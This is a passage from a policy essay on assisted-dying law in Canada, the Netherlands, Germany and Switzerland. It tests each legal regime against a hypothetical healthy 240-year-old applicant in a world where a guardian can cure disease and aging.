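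Money also does not answer the complaint about equality. When the law offers death to ill and disabled people and suicide prevention to everyone else, it can suggest that their lives are worth less. In *Truchon*, the Quebec court ruled that denying MAID to people who were not dying was discriminatory, but many disability advocates think that offering it to them is. The complaint is stronger in a world full of cures, where the only eligible people would be those who had kept a condition the guardian could remove, perhaps because they considered it part of who they were. Refusing everyone and letting everyone apply would both treat them the same as their healthy neighbors, so the complaint doesn't settle which the guardian should choose.

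### Bill C-41 and requests made in advance

People with early Alzheimer's disease have a problem like Audrey Parker's. If their deaths are not yet foreseeable, they must consent on the day of the assisted death, so they have to die while they still have capacity or lose the chance. On 27 October 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-41, which would let them request an assisted death in advance. The bill would also make the exclusion of mental illness permanent.

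According to Borden Ladner Gervais' *Bill C-41* (2026), a law firm's summary, she could sign a request only after being diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that was likely to permanently take away her capacity. A doctor or nurse practitioner would help her prepare it, and she would have to learn how the illness usually progresses and that better treatments might exist later. She would then list the "observable clinical manifestations" she expected would make her suffering intolerable. Quebec already has a similar system. Laurent Boisvert, a doctor who provides MAID there, says in CityNews' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026) that patients with dementia usually list no longer recognizing their family, needing help to eat or use the toilet, not knowing where they are, and becoming aggressive.

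Before anyone could act on the request, two independent practitioners would have to confirm that she had irreversibly lost capacity, that the signs kept recurring and that her decline was advanced. They would also have to find that she was suffering intolerably and that no "reasonable means" could relieve it. This wording replaces the ordinary test's reference to conditions the patient considers acceptable, presumably because she can no longer say what she accepts. Other people's judgment would therefore count for much more.

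The practitioner could not proceed if she refused or resisted by words, sounds or gestures. If it was unclear whether she was resisting, the practitioner would have to wait 30 days, and could then try again if she still met the criteria. The outcome would depend heavily on how people interpreted her behavior. Boisvert told the justice committee that he had provided four assisted deaths under advance requests in Quebec. According to Rebel News, he regards resistance in such patients as a symptom of the disease and sedates them.

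Each province would decide whether to allow advance requests and, before allowing them, would need laws on how to make, store and withdraw them. Quebec has accepted them since October 2024 and had 3,463 on its register by 4 October 2026, while Alberta has barred them. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Breaking down Bill C-41*, point out that the bill lacks two features of Quebec's law. In Quebec, a patient can name a trusted person to raise her request when the time comes, and health workers must check the register once they learn that she has lost capacity. With neither rule in place, health workers might not find out that a request exists.

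The bill passed second reading in the House of Commons by 225 votes to 89 in mid-November and went to the justice committee, as CityNews' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports. The committee was still hearing witnesses late that month and had not started its clause-by-clause review. Unless the House and the Senate both approve the bill by 17 March 2027, the current exclusion of mental illness will expire. Advance requests remain outside the federal law until the bill passes.

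### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Samir Sinha, a Toronto geriatrician who served on an expert panel on the subject, described the hardest case to CityNews. A woman writes that she wants to die once she no longer recognizes her children, but when that day comes, she seems happy. Boisvert would follow her written request because she made it while she had capacity. He thinks the real suffering is the loss of what she valued, even if she seems content. Catherine Ferrier, a Montreal geriatrician who opposes euthanasia, thinks no one can validly consent to death based on a guess about how they will feel years later in a different condition.

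There is some evidence that people misjudge what living with dementia is like. Western Standard's *Doctor 'alarmed' Liberal MAiD bill doesn't protect dementia patients* cites a 2020 British study of more than 1,000 pairs, in which people with dementia rated their quality of life higher than their caregivers did. But the study concerned mild to moderate dementia, and many of the signs that Quebec patients list come later. It also wouldn't persuade someone who simply doesn't want her life to end that way, even if she might be cheerful at the time. People can care in advance about a time when they will no longer care, as they do when they write a will.

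People without dementia also change their minds about MAID. The MP Todd Doherty told the House about his mother, who had leukemia, set a date for MAID and asked him to make a mixtape for it. When the doctors came to prepare her, she refused. Doherty was frustrated because he knew how much pain lay ahead, but he accepted that it was her choice, according to Western Standard's *Majority of MPs pass second reading of MAiD advance requests bill*. A woman with advanced dementia may not understand that there is anything to refuse.

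Bill C-41 mostly gives the later self priority over the earlier self who made the request. A patient can receive MAID under her earlier request only if she is now suffering and does not resist. According to the Western Standard, Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters that a patient who was still content with her life would not receive MAID even if she met every condition in her request.

Years usually pass between a request and its fulfilment, but with rejuvenation it could be centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that people keep 90% of what matters to them each decade. After 210 years, they would have kept 0.9^21, or about 11%. The true figure could be much higher, since values may settle with age instead of changing at a constant rate. Still, it is hard to see why a signed request should carry as much authority after two centuries as after two years.

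The guardian could cure dementia, so it would rarely need advance requests for death, but it might receive advance requests to be kept alive. The applicant, for example, might have told it at 30 never to let her die, however much she later begged. Such an instruction makes sense for getting her through a bad month, or perhaps a bad year, but at 240 she has lived seven-eighths of her life since she gave it.

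Bill C-41 lets a patient without capacity block her earlier request to die by resisting. This suggests that an applicant with capacity should be able to cancel an instruction she gave at 30, but the cases are not quite parallel. If doctors misread the patient's resistance, she stays alive and they can reassess her, whereas a mistake about the applicant would kill her. Someone could therefore consistently let a later self reject death but not choose it. However, the bill gives weight to an earlier decision only because the patient can no longer make a new one, and the applicant still can. Her instruction at 30 may be a reason to check that she has really changed her mind, but it is a poor reason to hold her to it for the next thousand years.

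### The applicant and her neighbor

The applicant fails the first part of the Canadian test because being 240 is not an illness, a disease or a disability. Her capabilities have not declined either. The third part covers psychological suffering and gives great weight to her own judgment, but it applies only to people with a medical condition. She could argue from *Truchon* that the state should not reserve MAID for the ill, since it may not reserve it for the dying. But *Carter* recognized the right only for people with a grievous medical condition, so she would be asking a court for a new right.

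Her neighbor, who is also 240, has a painful joint disease and can barely walk. The guardian could cure it painlessly in an afternoon, but the neighbor refuses treatment. Her suffering cannot be relieved on terms she accepts, so she satisfies the clause on acceptable treatment.

Whether she satisfies the rest depends on the words "incurable" and "irreversible", which the clause does not modify. As in Oregon, the question is whether a disease counts as incurable when the patient refuses the cure. Department of Justice Canada gives some support for saying it does, because it explains that patients would not have to accept treatments they found unacceptable. But it was discussing ways to relieve suffering, for patients who could seldom expect a complete cure.

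If such a disease does count, the neighbor can have an assisted death and the applicant cannot, though both want to die and both could be healthy tomorrow. It is hard to say why the disease should matter so much when the neighbor could accept the cure. Today, when a patient refuses treatment, the doctor usually learns something about the treatment, such as that a fourth round of chemotherapy would be worse than the cancer. When the cure is painless and certain, he may learn only that the patient wants to die.

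Like her neighbor, the applicant could try giving up rejuvenation, waiting until she became seriously ill and refusing the cure. She would not have to wait until she had six months to live, as she would in Oregon, so she might avoid years of illness. But Track 2 assessors are supposed to consider whether the suffering comes from the medical condition or from something else. If she told them truthfully that she had wanted to die for years before she fell ill, they might well turn her down.

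## The Netherlands: unbearable suffering and the completed life

Dutch law doesn't require a patient to be dying, but her doctor has to find her suffering understandable and agree with her that no reasonable alternative to death exists. The doctor of the applicant's neighbor could hardly agree if a painless cure for her joints were available the same afternoon. In Canada, she might obtain an assisted death by refusing the cure, because patients there decide which treatments they can accept.

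### What the doctor must be convinced of

Euthanasia and assisted suicide are both still crimes in the Netherlands. Since 2002, however, an Act has exempted doctors who report the death and meet six due-care criteria. RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the country's regional review committees, lists them. The doctor must

- be convinced that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered,
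- be convinced that her suffering is unbearable and without prospect of improvement,
- have informed her about her situation and prospects,
- have concluded together with her that there is no reasonable alternative,
- have consulted at least one other, independent doctor, who has seen her and given a written opinion, and
- carry out the procedure with due medical care.

A patient who meets every condition still has no claim to an assisted death, because her doctor may refuse.

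Suffering is unbearable if the particular patient cannot bear it, given her history, personality, values and strength. Her word alone is not enough, because the doctor must be able to understand why she cannot bear it. Her suffering is without prospect of improvement if nobody can cure the condition causing it or ease the symptoms enough to make it bearable. The committees count only treatments that are realistic and, from the patient's point of view, reasonable.

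One case in the report shows how much this leaves to the patient. A woman of over 100 could barely hear, saw poorly, was incontinent, had growing pain and often fell. She had always looked after herself, but after another fall she no longer could. She refused home care, so she stopped showering and changing her clothes, and she also refused to move to a care home. Her doctor saw no way left to make her suffering bearable, and the committee accepted this. Someone could presumably have washed and dressed her, but the doctor did not treat that as a reasonable alternative for a woman who valued her independence so highly.

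### Review after the death

In the Netherlands, unlike in Oregon, a committee reviews every assisted death that a doctor reports. The doctor notifies the municipal coroner, who sends the file to one of five regional committees, where a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist assess it. In 2025 about 95% of the files raised no questions at first reading, and the committees handled these online. They discuss the others at a meeting and may call in the reporting doctor to explain. If they find that the doctor broke the rules, the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate decide whether to take action.

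The panels decide for themselves whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the procedure properly. They check only whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced that the patient's request, suffering and lack of alternatives met the legal criteria.

The committees ruled against doctors seven times in 2025. Five rulings concerned the procedure itself. In the sixth case, the doctor had sat in on the independent consultation, and in the seventh, the doctor had not obtained an independent psychiatrist's opinion on a patient with a mental disorder. The committees did not find in any of these cases that the patient's suffering had been bearable or treatable. This may be because Dutch doctors judge suffering very carefully, or because the committees seldom second-guess them. Knowing how many requests doctors refuse, and why, would help explain the pattern,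 but the RTE has no figures on this and says only that refusals may be more common than assisted deaths.

Review after the death can deter careless doctors, but it can't help a patient who died by mistake. The woman of over 100 would have lost a few years at most if her doctor had been wrong. A society in which a patient could lose 1,400 years would probably want the committee to review each case before the death.

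### The 2025 figures

The committees received 10,341 notifications in 2025, equal to 5.97% of all deaths in the Netherlands. This share is higher than Canada's 5.1% in 2024 and about six times Oregon's. Notifications rose by 3.8%, after a 10% rise the year before, according to the health minister's letter to parliament (Hermans, 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*). Doctors performed euthanasia in 98% of the cases, and nearly all the others were assisted suicides.

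| Main ground for the request | Notifications, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5,355 | 51.8% |
| Several physical conditions together | 1,908 | 18.5% |
| Disorders of the nervous system | 719 | 7.0% |
| Heart and vascular disease | 509 | 4.9% |
| Dementia | 499 | 4.8% |
| Multiple geriatric syndromes | 475 | 4.6% |
| Lung disease | 335 | 3.2% |
| Other conditions | 287 | 2.8% |
| Mental disorders | 174 | 1.7% |
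| Mental and physical disorders together | 80 | 0.8% |

Of the 499 patients with dementia, 492 still had capacity. Dutch law lets a doctor act on an earlier written request after a patient has lost capacity, as Canada's Bill C-41 would, but hardly anyone dies this way.

"Multiple geriatric syndromes" means the accumulated ailments of old age, such as poor sight and hearing, brittle bones, worn joints, bad balance and failing memory. None of them has to be life-threatening. The committees put patients who also have cancer, dementia or damage from a stroke in a different category, so this one contains people whose trouble is aging itself. There were 475 such patients, up from 397 a year earlier, and 290 of them were 90 or older. The share of doctors who could imagine helping such patients rose from 23% in 2016 to 41% in 2022, according to the doctors' federation KNMG (2024).

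Rejuvenation would eliminate this category, since every complaint on the list comes from having an old body. It would also prevent much of the dementia and heart disease. Three-quarters of all the patients were over 70, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026). A guardian able to cure illness could help most of the younger ones. The remaining requests would come from people with mental disorders that the guardian could not treat, if any exist, and from people like the applicant, whom the Act does not cover.

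### The senator who was tired of life

The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that being tired of life is not a ground for an assisted death. The case concerned Edward Brongersma, an 86-year-old former senator whose family doctor had helped him to die. Tweede Kamer's *Advies van de Afdeling advisering van de Raad van State* (2023), a parliamentary paper on a later bill, summarizes the case. Brongersma had various complaints of old age but no serious physical illness or psychiatric disorder. He suffered from physical decline, loneliness and dependence on others, and he felt that his life had no point. Above all, he feared that it might go on like this for years and that he would become too frail to end it himself.

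The Court held that the doctor had gone beyond his expertise, because medical training qualifies a doctor to judge whether suffering is unbearable, hopeless or untreatable only when it comes mainly from a recognized physical or mental illness. He therefore could not defend himself by claiming that he had faced an emergency in which his duty to the law conflicted with his duty to the patient. Eight years earlier, the same court had said that the cause of a person's suffering does not affect how badly they feel it. It now explained that it had meant only suffering from illness.

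This reasoning is about who may judge suffering, not whether Brongersma's was unbearable. A doctor's authority has to end somewhere, and a doctor probably knows no more about loneliness or pointlessness than a novelist or a priest does. But if doctors' lack of expertise is the only obstacle, the law could appoint someone who has it. The guardian would understand both illness and despair better than any doctor, so the Court's argument would give it no reason to refuse the applicant. She would still have to satisfy the Act itself, whose parliamentary history also shows that the suffering must have a medical dimension.

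The line is also less clear in practice than in the judgment. A man with Brongersma's complaints might qualify today if a doctor decided that his poor eyesight, stiff joints and unsteady walk together amounted to a medical condition. The woman aged over 100 was lonely and afraid of dependence too. She probably had more wrong with her body than he did, but their cases seem to differ only in degree.

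### Who wants to die without being seriously ill

The Dutch health ministry wanted to know how many people like Brongersma there were before deciding whether to help them, so it commissioned the PERSPECTIEF study. Els van Wijngaarden led the study and published it with colleagues in January 2020. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of people aged 55 and over, 21,294 of whom completed an online questionnaire. They also surveyed 1,054 family doctors, held in-depth interviews and followed some interviewees over time.

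According to the Tweede Kamer paper, the researchers estimated that 0.18% of Dutch people over 55, or about 10,000, actively wished to end their lives without being seriously ill. Slightly more than a third wanted help, and the rest preferred to act alone. About 1,700, or 17%, were 75 or older. That age group makes up roughly a quarter of Dutch people over 55, so the active wish was, if anything, less common among the oldest.

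More than half the group lived alone, and half came from what the study called a lower social class. Women and city dwellers were overrepresented. Most had many physical and mental complaints, though none was seriously ill. Brooding, money worries, illness, loneliness, dependence and the feeling of being a burden all made the wish stronger. A survey like this can't show which of these caused the wish, because wanting to die may also make a person brood more and see fewer friends.

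The wish came and went with people's circumstances, and its strength usually varied over time. For some, it was more a thought about the future than a plan. Some of the people the researchers followed lost the wish or felt it less, and renewed connection with other people was crucial to that change. Others ended their lives between two interviews. Many respondents liked the idea of having a lethal drug at hand, but the researchers could not tell whether they would take it or only wanted to own it. It is also unclear whether people in Oregon who left their prescriptions unused had intended to take the drug or only wanted to have it.

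Two of the findings bear on the applicant. The first is that the large survey found no evidence of a group of healthy people over 70 who were not suffering but persistently and actively wanted to die. If she is content and simply feels her life is complete, she belongs to a group that nobody has yet found, although a survey could easily miss a few such people. The second is that 28% of those with an active wish to die, which would be about 2,800 people in the Dutch population, said they had felt it all their lives. Old age cannot have caused a wish that someone already had at 20, so rejuvenation would probably not remove it.

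### The bill on completed life

The liberal party D66 has proposed a separate law for old people who want to die but have no medical grounds for euthanasia. The Dutch call this situation a "completed life". Pia Dijkstra, a member of parliament for the party, introduced the bill in 2020, and her successor Podt submitted an amended version in November 2023.

*Voorstel van wet zoals gewijzigd naar aanleiding van het advies* (Podt, 2023) would let people aged 75 or over apply for help to end their life if they are Dutch or have lived in the Netherlands for two years. The applicant would see an "end-of-life counsellor", a new profession open to doctors, nurses, psychotherapists and health psychologists who have taken an extra course. The counsellor would have to get information about the applicant's health from their doctor, ask whether they have involved family or friends, and establish that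 they have capacity. A second, independent counsellor would also have to see the applicant. The bill allows only assisted suicide, in the counsellor's presence, and a review committee would assess each case afterwards.

The applicant would not have to show that she was suffering, but the counsellor would have to be convinced, after at least three conversations over at least six months, that her request was voluntary, well considered and lasting. Doubts would not rule her out as long as her request stayed consistent. She and the counsellor would also have to agree that other help with the reasons behind her request was "not wanted". The 2002 Act requires the doctor and patient to conclude that no reasonable alternative exists, whereas the bill would let her turn down even an excellent one, which puts it closer to the Canadian clause on acceptable treatment.

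### The objections

The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government and parliament on legislation, told parliament in December 2020 not to take up the original bill unless D66 changed it. The Council accepted that the state may allow assisted suicide for people who are not ill. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to protect people from hasty, ill-informed or involuntary decisions to die. The Council thought the bill's safeguards were too weak to do this, given how changeable the wish to die was in the PERSPECTIEF study.

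The original text required only two months between conversations. The Council wanted a period long enough to show that the wish was stable, coherent and stronger than any wish for other kinds of help. Podt agreed that two months was too short and lengthened the procedure. She did not want it to become an exam, though, and added that what people said in the conversations mattered more than the time between them.

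Podt conceded less on alternatives. The Council wanted the law to require that the counsellor and applicant find no reasonable solution. In her reply, which the Tweede Kamer printed with the advice, Podt argued that they would already have to go through every form of help, including help with money problems, before they could agree that none was wanted. If an old woman learned that help existed and still preferred to die, this could show how well she had considered her request. The disagreement is substantive, because a lonely man who is offered company and declines it has made an informed choice, but he may have declined because loneliness has convinced him that nobody would enjoy his visits. The PERSPECTIEF interviews suggest that this matters, since some people stopped wishing to die once they felt they had a useful role in society.

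The Council also disliked the term "completed life", which suggests a contented person who has done everything she set out to do. It proposed "suffering from life" instead. Podt kept the older term because a person can wish to die without suffering. She could cite van Wijngaarden, who had rejected "suffering from life" but thought "completed life" was a bad name too.

KNMG repeated many of the Council's objections in March 2024 and was more hostile to the idea. It thought the people in the study need help with living more than help with dying. It warned that a patient whom a doctor had turned down under the 2002 Act could go to a counsellor, who would not have to ask whether her suffering was unbearable or treatable. Doctors would then apply a stricter test to people with a serious disease than counsellors would apply to people without one. This would be strange, since professional guidelines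 tell doctors to be especially careful when physical illness is not the main problem.

Podt had already said that her procedure was different, not lighter, and in some respects heavier, because it set a minimum period and the 2002 Act does not. An old person who satisfied both laws could choose between them. Her argument answers the complaint about paperwork but not KNMG's main point, because a longer procedure would not stop someone who failed the Act's test of suffering from using her law.

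KNMG's own position is somewhat awkward, however. It argues that a new law is unnecessary because most of these people have enough medical problems to qualify under the present one. If so, many of the people who supposedly need help with living could already get a doctor's help to die, and KNMG does not object to that. The bill would then matter mainly to the few whom doctors turn away. If a third of the 1,700 people over 75 wanted help to die, the same share as in the study's whole group, that would be about 600 people at any time.

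### Why 75?

D66 gave several reasons for the age limit. By 75, most people have faced hard decisions and unexpected changes, which helps them judge whether life is still worth living. Younger people have a long future in which their circumstances could improve, and that chance shrinks with age. The losses that lead people to consider their lives complete also become more common from about 75.

The Council asked for evidence for the limit, not for a different limit, because most people with an active wish to die were between 55 and 75. Podt answered elsewhere in her reply that the survey showed a significant increase in wishes to die after 75, and that family doctors mostly recognized the description in patients of that age. The increase may be real for milder wishes, but it does not fit the estimate of 1,700. KNMG, citing the same study, says the wish to end one's life is unrelated to age.

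KNMG calls the limit unjustified discrimination and expects it to fail under Dutch equal-treatment law. It argues that the limit lacks the objective basis that an age limit for buying tobacco has. When a young person wants to die, doctors call it suicidality and try to prevent it. Under the bill, they would treat the same wish in a woman of 75 as self-determination, which implies that old people's lives deserve less protection. Some old people might even feel that they had to justify staying alive. D66 could reply that every age limit is somewhat arbitrary and that a cautious law has to start somewhere, but that argument is stronger for a limit that protects people until they are mature than for one that removes protection in old age.

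### The applicant at 240

The 2002 Act excludes the applicant. She has no recognized illness, so under the Brongersma judgment no doctor may assess her suffering, if she suffers at all. She could stop rejuvenation and, after sixty years or so, develop the poor sight, hearing and joints of a Dutch patient with multiple geriatric syndromes. But the guardian could reverse all of this, so her suffering would not be without prospect of improvement. She might cite the woman of over 100, whose refusal of a care home did not count against her. But that woman would have lost her independence by accepting. Since rejuvenation would restore the applicant's independence, a doctor would find it hard to say it was not a reasonable alternative.

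She would qualify under the D66 bill if she lived in the Netherlands. She is well over 75, has capacity and has wanted to die for ten years. She would have to hear what other help the guardian could offer, but she could refuse it. Of the laws and bills considered so far, this is the first under which she could have an assisted death without making herself ill.

However, the age limit would have lost most of its purpose, which is to single out the old. If people lived 1,400 years on average and births only replaced deaths, about 95% of the population (e^(−75/1,400)) would be over 75, and the limit would exclude only children and the young.

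The reasons for the age limit also support opposite conclusions once people stop aging. A woman of 240 has had three times as long as a Dutch applicant of 75 to find out what she values, so the argument from experience supports her eligibility even more strongly. The argument from a short future counts against it, because she has as many years ahead as she had at 25, and her circumstances could improve in any of them. Raising the age limit wouldn't help, because a limit based on the years remaining would exclude everyone who continued rejuvenation, however old they were.

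The limit could still protect the young. Suppose a man of 40 in the guardian's world has wanted to die since he was 30. The bill would make him wait until 75, which is 35 years out of an expected 1,400, and he might well change his mind. A defender of the limit could say that this is a short wait to avoid ending such a long life by mistake. But those years would pass no faster for him than for a man of 40 now, even though many more could follow.

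## Germany and Switzerland: help to die without any illness

The *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* of Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, recognizes a right to end one's own life and to accept help from anyone willing to give it. The right belongs to everyone who can decide freely, so the man of 40 would not have to wait until he was 75, and nobody could turn him away for being healthy. In *Carter*, by contrast, the Canadian court required a grievous medical condition.

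### The law the court struck down

Suicide is generally legal to assist in Germany, as is suicide itself. In 2015 parliament made an exception in Section 217 of the Criminal Code, under which anyone who provided, procured or arranged an opportunity for suicide "as a professionalised service" could be fined or imprisoned for up to three years. "Professionalised" meant that the helper intended to do it repeatedly, paid or not. A relative or close friend who helped once was exempt. Parliament feared that old and ill people would feel expected to die if help became routine. It also doubted that right-to-die associations checked carefully whether their clients really wanted to die.

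Seriously ill people, associations, doctors and lawyers challenged the law, and two of them died before the court ruled. The court accepted that parliament's fears were plausible, though no study had proved that available help puts pressure on people. But once the associations had stopped work, a person who wanted help needed a willing doctor. Few doctors were willing, and professional rules in much of Germany forbade them to help. Parliament had improved palliative care at the same time, but the court found that this did not help people who still wanted to die. It also held that the state could not rely on people going abroad to exercise a right it owed them at home. The court declared the ban void because it left people with a right they could seldom use in practice.

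One complainant said that an association's promise of help, made before the ban, had let him accept his illness instead of killing himself early. Experts in psychiatry and suicide research told the court that knowing help is available can, at least to a limited extent, keep people from killing themselves.

### Why illness does not matter

The court derived the right from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Article 1(1) protects human dignity, and Article 2(1) protects the free development of one's personality. Dignity requires the state to treat each person as capable of running her own life and never as a "mere object". She cannot run her own life if the state forces her to live in a way that contradicts her idea of who she is, and no decision affects that idea more than the decision to die. The right therefore includes suicide as well as refusing treatment. It also includes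 accepting help that others offer, because many people cannot end their lives in a bearable way alone.

An opponent could object that suicide destroys the person whose dignity the constitution protects. The court answered that someone who freely chooses to die acts as a conscious subject to the end, and that dignity is the reason to respect their choice. This does not fully answer the objection, because the applicant would give up some 1,400 years of further choices, and a person who valued self-determination above everything might want to keep them. That argument could be raised with her while she is deciding, but it does not obviously give the state a right to decide for her.

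If the law accepted only certain reasons for dying, somebody would have to judge people's motives, which the court thought incompatible with the Basic Law's idea of freedom. A person may apply her own standards, however irrational they seem to others, and owes nobody a justification. The right therefore applies at every stage of life, with or without a disease, so the age limit in the Dutch completed-life bill would presumably fail in Germany. Brongersma's doctor lost his case in the Netherlands because doctors have no expertise in suffering that does not come from illness. This problem does not arise in Germany, because nobody has to assess the suffering.

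### What makes a decision free

The court set four conditions for a free decision. The person must

- be able to form her will freely and act on it, without an acute mental disorder influencing her,
- know everything relevant to the decision, including the alternatives to suicide and what they would lead to,
- be under no undue influence or pressure, and
- have a wish that is lasting to some degree and rests on "a certain internal stability".

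The last condition is the main protection against a passing crisis. Experts told the court that 80 to 90% of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later consider it a mistake. That is a strong reason to stop someone from acting on impulse, but it isn't much evidence about a wish that has lasted ten years.

Parliament can turn these conditions into a procedure. It can require counseling and waiting periods, license the associations, ban especially dangerous practices and punish people who break the rules. It can also demand more evidence that a wish is serious and lasting in some circumstances than in others. But it cannot require an incurable or terminal illness, or forbid assistance merely to keep the number of assisted suicides low or to express disapproval. Whatever the procedure, a person who meets the conditions must have a realistic chance of finding help.

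Nobody has to help another person die, so the right is a liberty and not a claim against any particular doctor. But it restricts the state more than an ordinary liberty would, because the state must not make laws that leave people without willing helpers.

### Six years without a statute

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has not yet passed such a procedure. In 2023 it considered two bills that would have let pharmacies or doctors supply a lethal drug for assisted suicide, according to *BVerfG, Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 26. Februar 2020, Auszüge* (2022) by Lars Castellucci, a member who sponsored one of them. The bills were similar but differed over how strict the procedure should be, as Buschow explains in *Sterbehilfe*, and neither won a majority. In February 2026 a group that included supporters of both bills hoped to introduce a joint one by the summer. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's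 *Begleiteter Suizid* reported in November that there was still no new law.

In September 2026 the Deutscher Juristentag, a national congress of lawyers, called for a law requiring assessment and information, according to beck-aktuell's *Regulierung der Sterbehilfe* (2026). A month later, representatives of more than 30 medical societies published the first guideline on requests for assisted suicide. It recommends a waiting period and a second assessor, Deutschlandfunk's *Sterbehilfe* (2026) reports, but it does not have the force of a statute.

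The three large right-to-die associations reported 1,288 assisted suicides in 2025, out of 11,334 suicides in all, according to Berndt's *Wenn der Patient um den Tod bittet*. There were about 350 in 2021, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Immer mehr Menschen suchen Hilfe beim Suizid*. The associations' number rose by almost a third from 2024, when they had 977. The figure often given for 2024, 1,200, makes the increase look smaller because it includes an estimated 200 to 250 deaths outside the associations, as ExtremNews' *DGHS schätzt Zahl der Freitodbegleitungen in 2024 auf 1.200* shows.

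Even so, assisted suicide is rare in Germany. Suicides made up 1.1% of all deaths in 2025, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ethik und Medizin*, so the associations' cases come to roughly one death in 800. Oregon's share is about one in 100, and the Dutch share, which is nearly all euthanasia, is about one in 17. The German count leaves out doctors who work alone, but their cases would have to outnumber the associations' several times over for Germany to match Oregon. Of the three, Germany has the widest right to die and the smallest share of assisted deaths. This may be because euthanasia is still a crime there and because only a third of doctors in a survey by the university hospital in Halle said they would help. Assisted deaths could become much more common if either changed.

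Most people who use the right are old and ill, although the law does not require them to be. The DGHS, the largest of the three associations, received most of its requests in 2024 from people in their eighties. The most common reason was having several illnesses at once. The second was being tired of life, which more people cited than cancer. Rejuvenation would remove the most common reason, but it might not help some of those who are tired of life.

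### Whether Germany protects people too little

Ulrich Hegerl, who heads a German foundation for depression and suicide prevention, calls the German position "extreme" because a person needs neither a terminal disease nor incurable suffering to get help to die. He fears that more mentally ill people who are not deciding freely will die this way, according to Kosmo's *11.334 Suizide in einem Jahr*. In an interview summarized in finanzen.at's *Ärztepräsident begrüßt Neuanlauf zur Regelung der Sterbehilfe* (2025), Klaus Reinhardt, president of the German Medical Association, said "That should never have happened" of a man with treatable depression who had died with the help of an assisted-dying association.

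The court had heard similar worries from its experts, who estimated that about 90% of people who kill themselves have a mental disorder, and that depression limits the capacity to consent in 20 to 25% of them. The chairman of one association said that before 2015 a doctor looked for signs of impaired capacity, but the association often helped people without checking their medical records or making sure that a specialist had examined them.

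Defenders of the judgment can reply that it never required such loose practice. A man whose depression was distorting his decision would not meet the court's conditions, and parliament could have required an independent psychiatrist to see him. This is a good answer to Reinhardt, who wants a law to ensure that each wish to die is free and lasting. It does not satisfy Hegerl, who regrets the loss of the illness requirement, which no ordinary statute can restore.

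The best argument for that requirement is that free will is hard to assess. Even doctors often overlook depression, whereas advanced cancer shows up on a scan. A law that required both illness and free will would prevent some of the mistakes that a test of free will alone lets through. But these would mostly be mistakes about healthy people, and the court's experts said that depression is especially common among the old and seriously ill who kill themselves. The law would also exclude healthy people who had decided freely. How much this exclusion matters depends on how often assessors are wrong, which nobody has measured in Germany. If a guardian could reliably recognize depression, a second barrier would be much less necessary.

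### Switzerland and the helper's motive

Under Article 115 of the Swiss Criminal Code, anyone who encourages or assists a suicide for selfish motives can be imprisoned for up to five years. A nephew who helps his aunt to die because he wants her money commits a crime, but a friend who helps her out of sympathy does not. The article sets no condition about illness, age or nationality, which is why foreigners can travel to Switzerland to die. Euthanasia is a crime there, so the person who wants to die must perform the final act herself. She must also have the mental capacity to make the decision.

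In practice, a person needs a doctor's prescription for the lethal drug, and the medical profession's rules are stricter than the criminal law. Under the guidelines of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, which the Swiss Medical Association adopted in 2022, the patient must be suffering unbearably from an illness or a serious loss of function. Other help must have failed or be unacceptable to the patient, and the doctor must find the wish to die understandable. The guidelines do not accept assisted suicide for healthy people, but a doctor who ignores them does not necessarily commit a crime. In March 2024 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Pierre Beck, a Geneva doctor who had prescribed the drug to a healthy woman of 86 who did not want to outlive her seriously ill husband.

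Exit, the largest Swiss assisted suicide association, helped 1,421 people die in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Exit registers increase in number of assisted suicides in Switzerland*. Their average age was 80, 32% had terminal cancer and 23% had several disorders. Exit had 195,836 members at the end of the year, nearly 140 for each person it helped that year, so most members presumably want to have the option more than to use it soon.

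The need for a prescription led to *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), a case before the European Court of Human Rights. Ernst Haas, who had lived with bipolar disorder for about twenty years, wanted the state to let him get the drug without a prescription. He had written to 170 psychiatrists, and none had agreed to help. The judges held that a person who can decide freely has a right to choose how and when to die, as part of the right to respect for private life. They nevertheless ruled against Haas, because a state may require a prescription to prevent abuse and to make sure that the decision is free. The Bundesverfassungsgericht relied on *Haas* in its own ruling and cited the European judges' view that the right must not be "merely theoretical or illusory". After 170 refusals, Haas might have doubted that his right was more than theoretical, though the European judges were not convinced that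 it was impossible for him to find a specialist.

### David Goodall

David Goodall, an English-born Australian ecologist, flew from Perth to Switzerland in May 2018 and died there at 104 with the help of a right-to-die association. He had no terminal disease, so he could not have used Oregon's law, and no Australian state yet had an assisted-dying law in force. He told journalists he regretted reaching that age. His sight and mobility were failing, and he had fallen at home and lain there for about two days before anyone found him.

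He probably would not have wanted to die in 2018 if he had had a young body. He could have seen well, walked in the bush and lived alone without fear of another fall. He also plainly liked his work, because at 102 he had fought his university's attempt to make him leave his campus office. His regret about his age was probably about what it had done to him.

However, Goodall had supported the right to die for many years and might eventually have used it anyway. A new body would not have brought back the friends he had outlived, although in the guardian's world most of them would still be alive. He might have been content for another century and then tired of ecology, or of everything. His case shows that a person can want to die without having a fatal disease, but it is weak evidence that a healthy person would.

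### The applicant passes

The applicant meets all four German conditions. She is of sound mind, and the guardian can tell her about every alternative. Nobody is pressing her to die, and any pressure is more likely to come from the guardian, urging her to live. Her wish to die has lasted ten years, which is long enough by any standard that German doctors now use. She would have to perform the final act herself, and she is fit enough to do it. Her neighbor with the painful joints would also qualify, and neither woman would have to fall ill, stay ill or explain why she refused a cure.

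Germany's law depends less on medicine than the others considered so far. Doctors still help establish that a decision is free, and someone still has to prescribe the drug, but ending disease and aging would not change the right itself.

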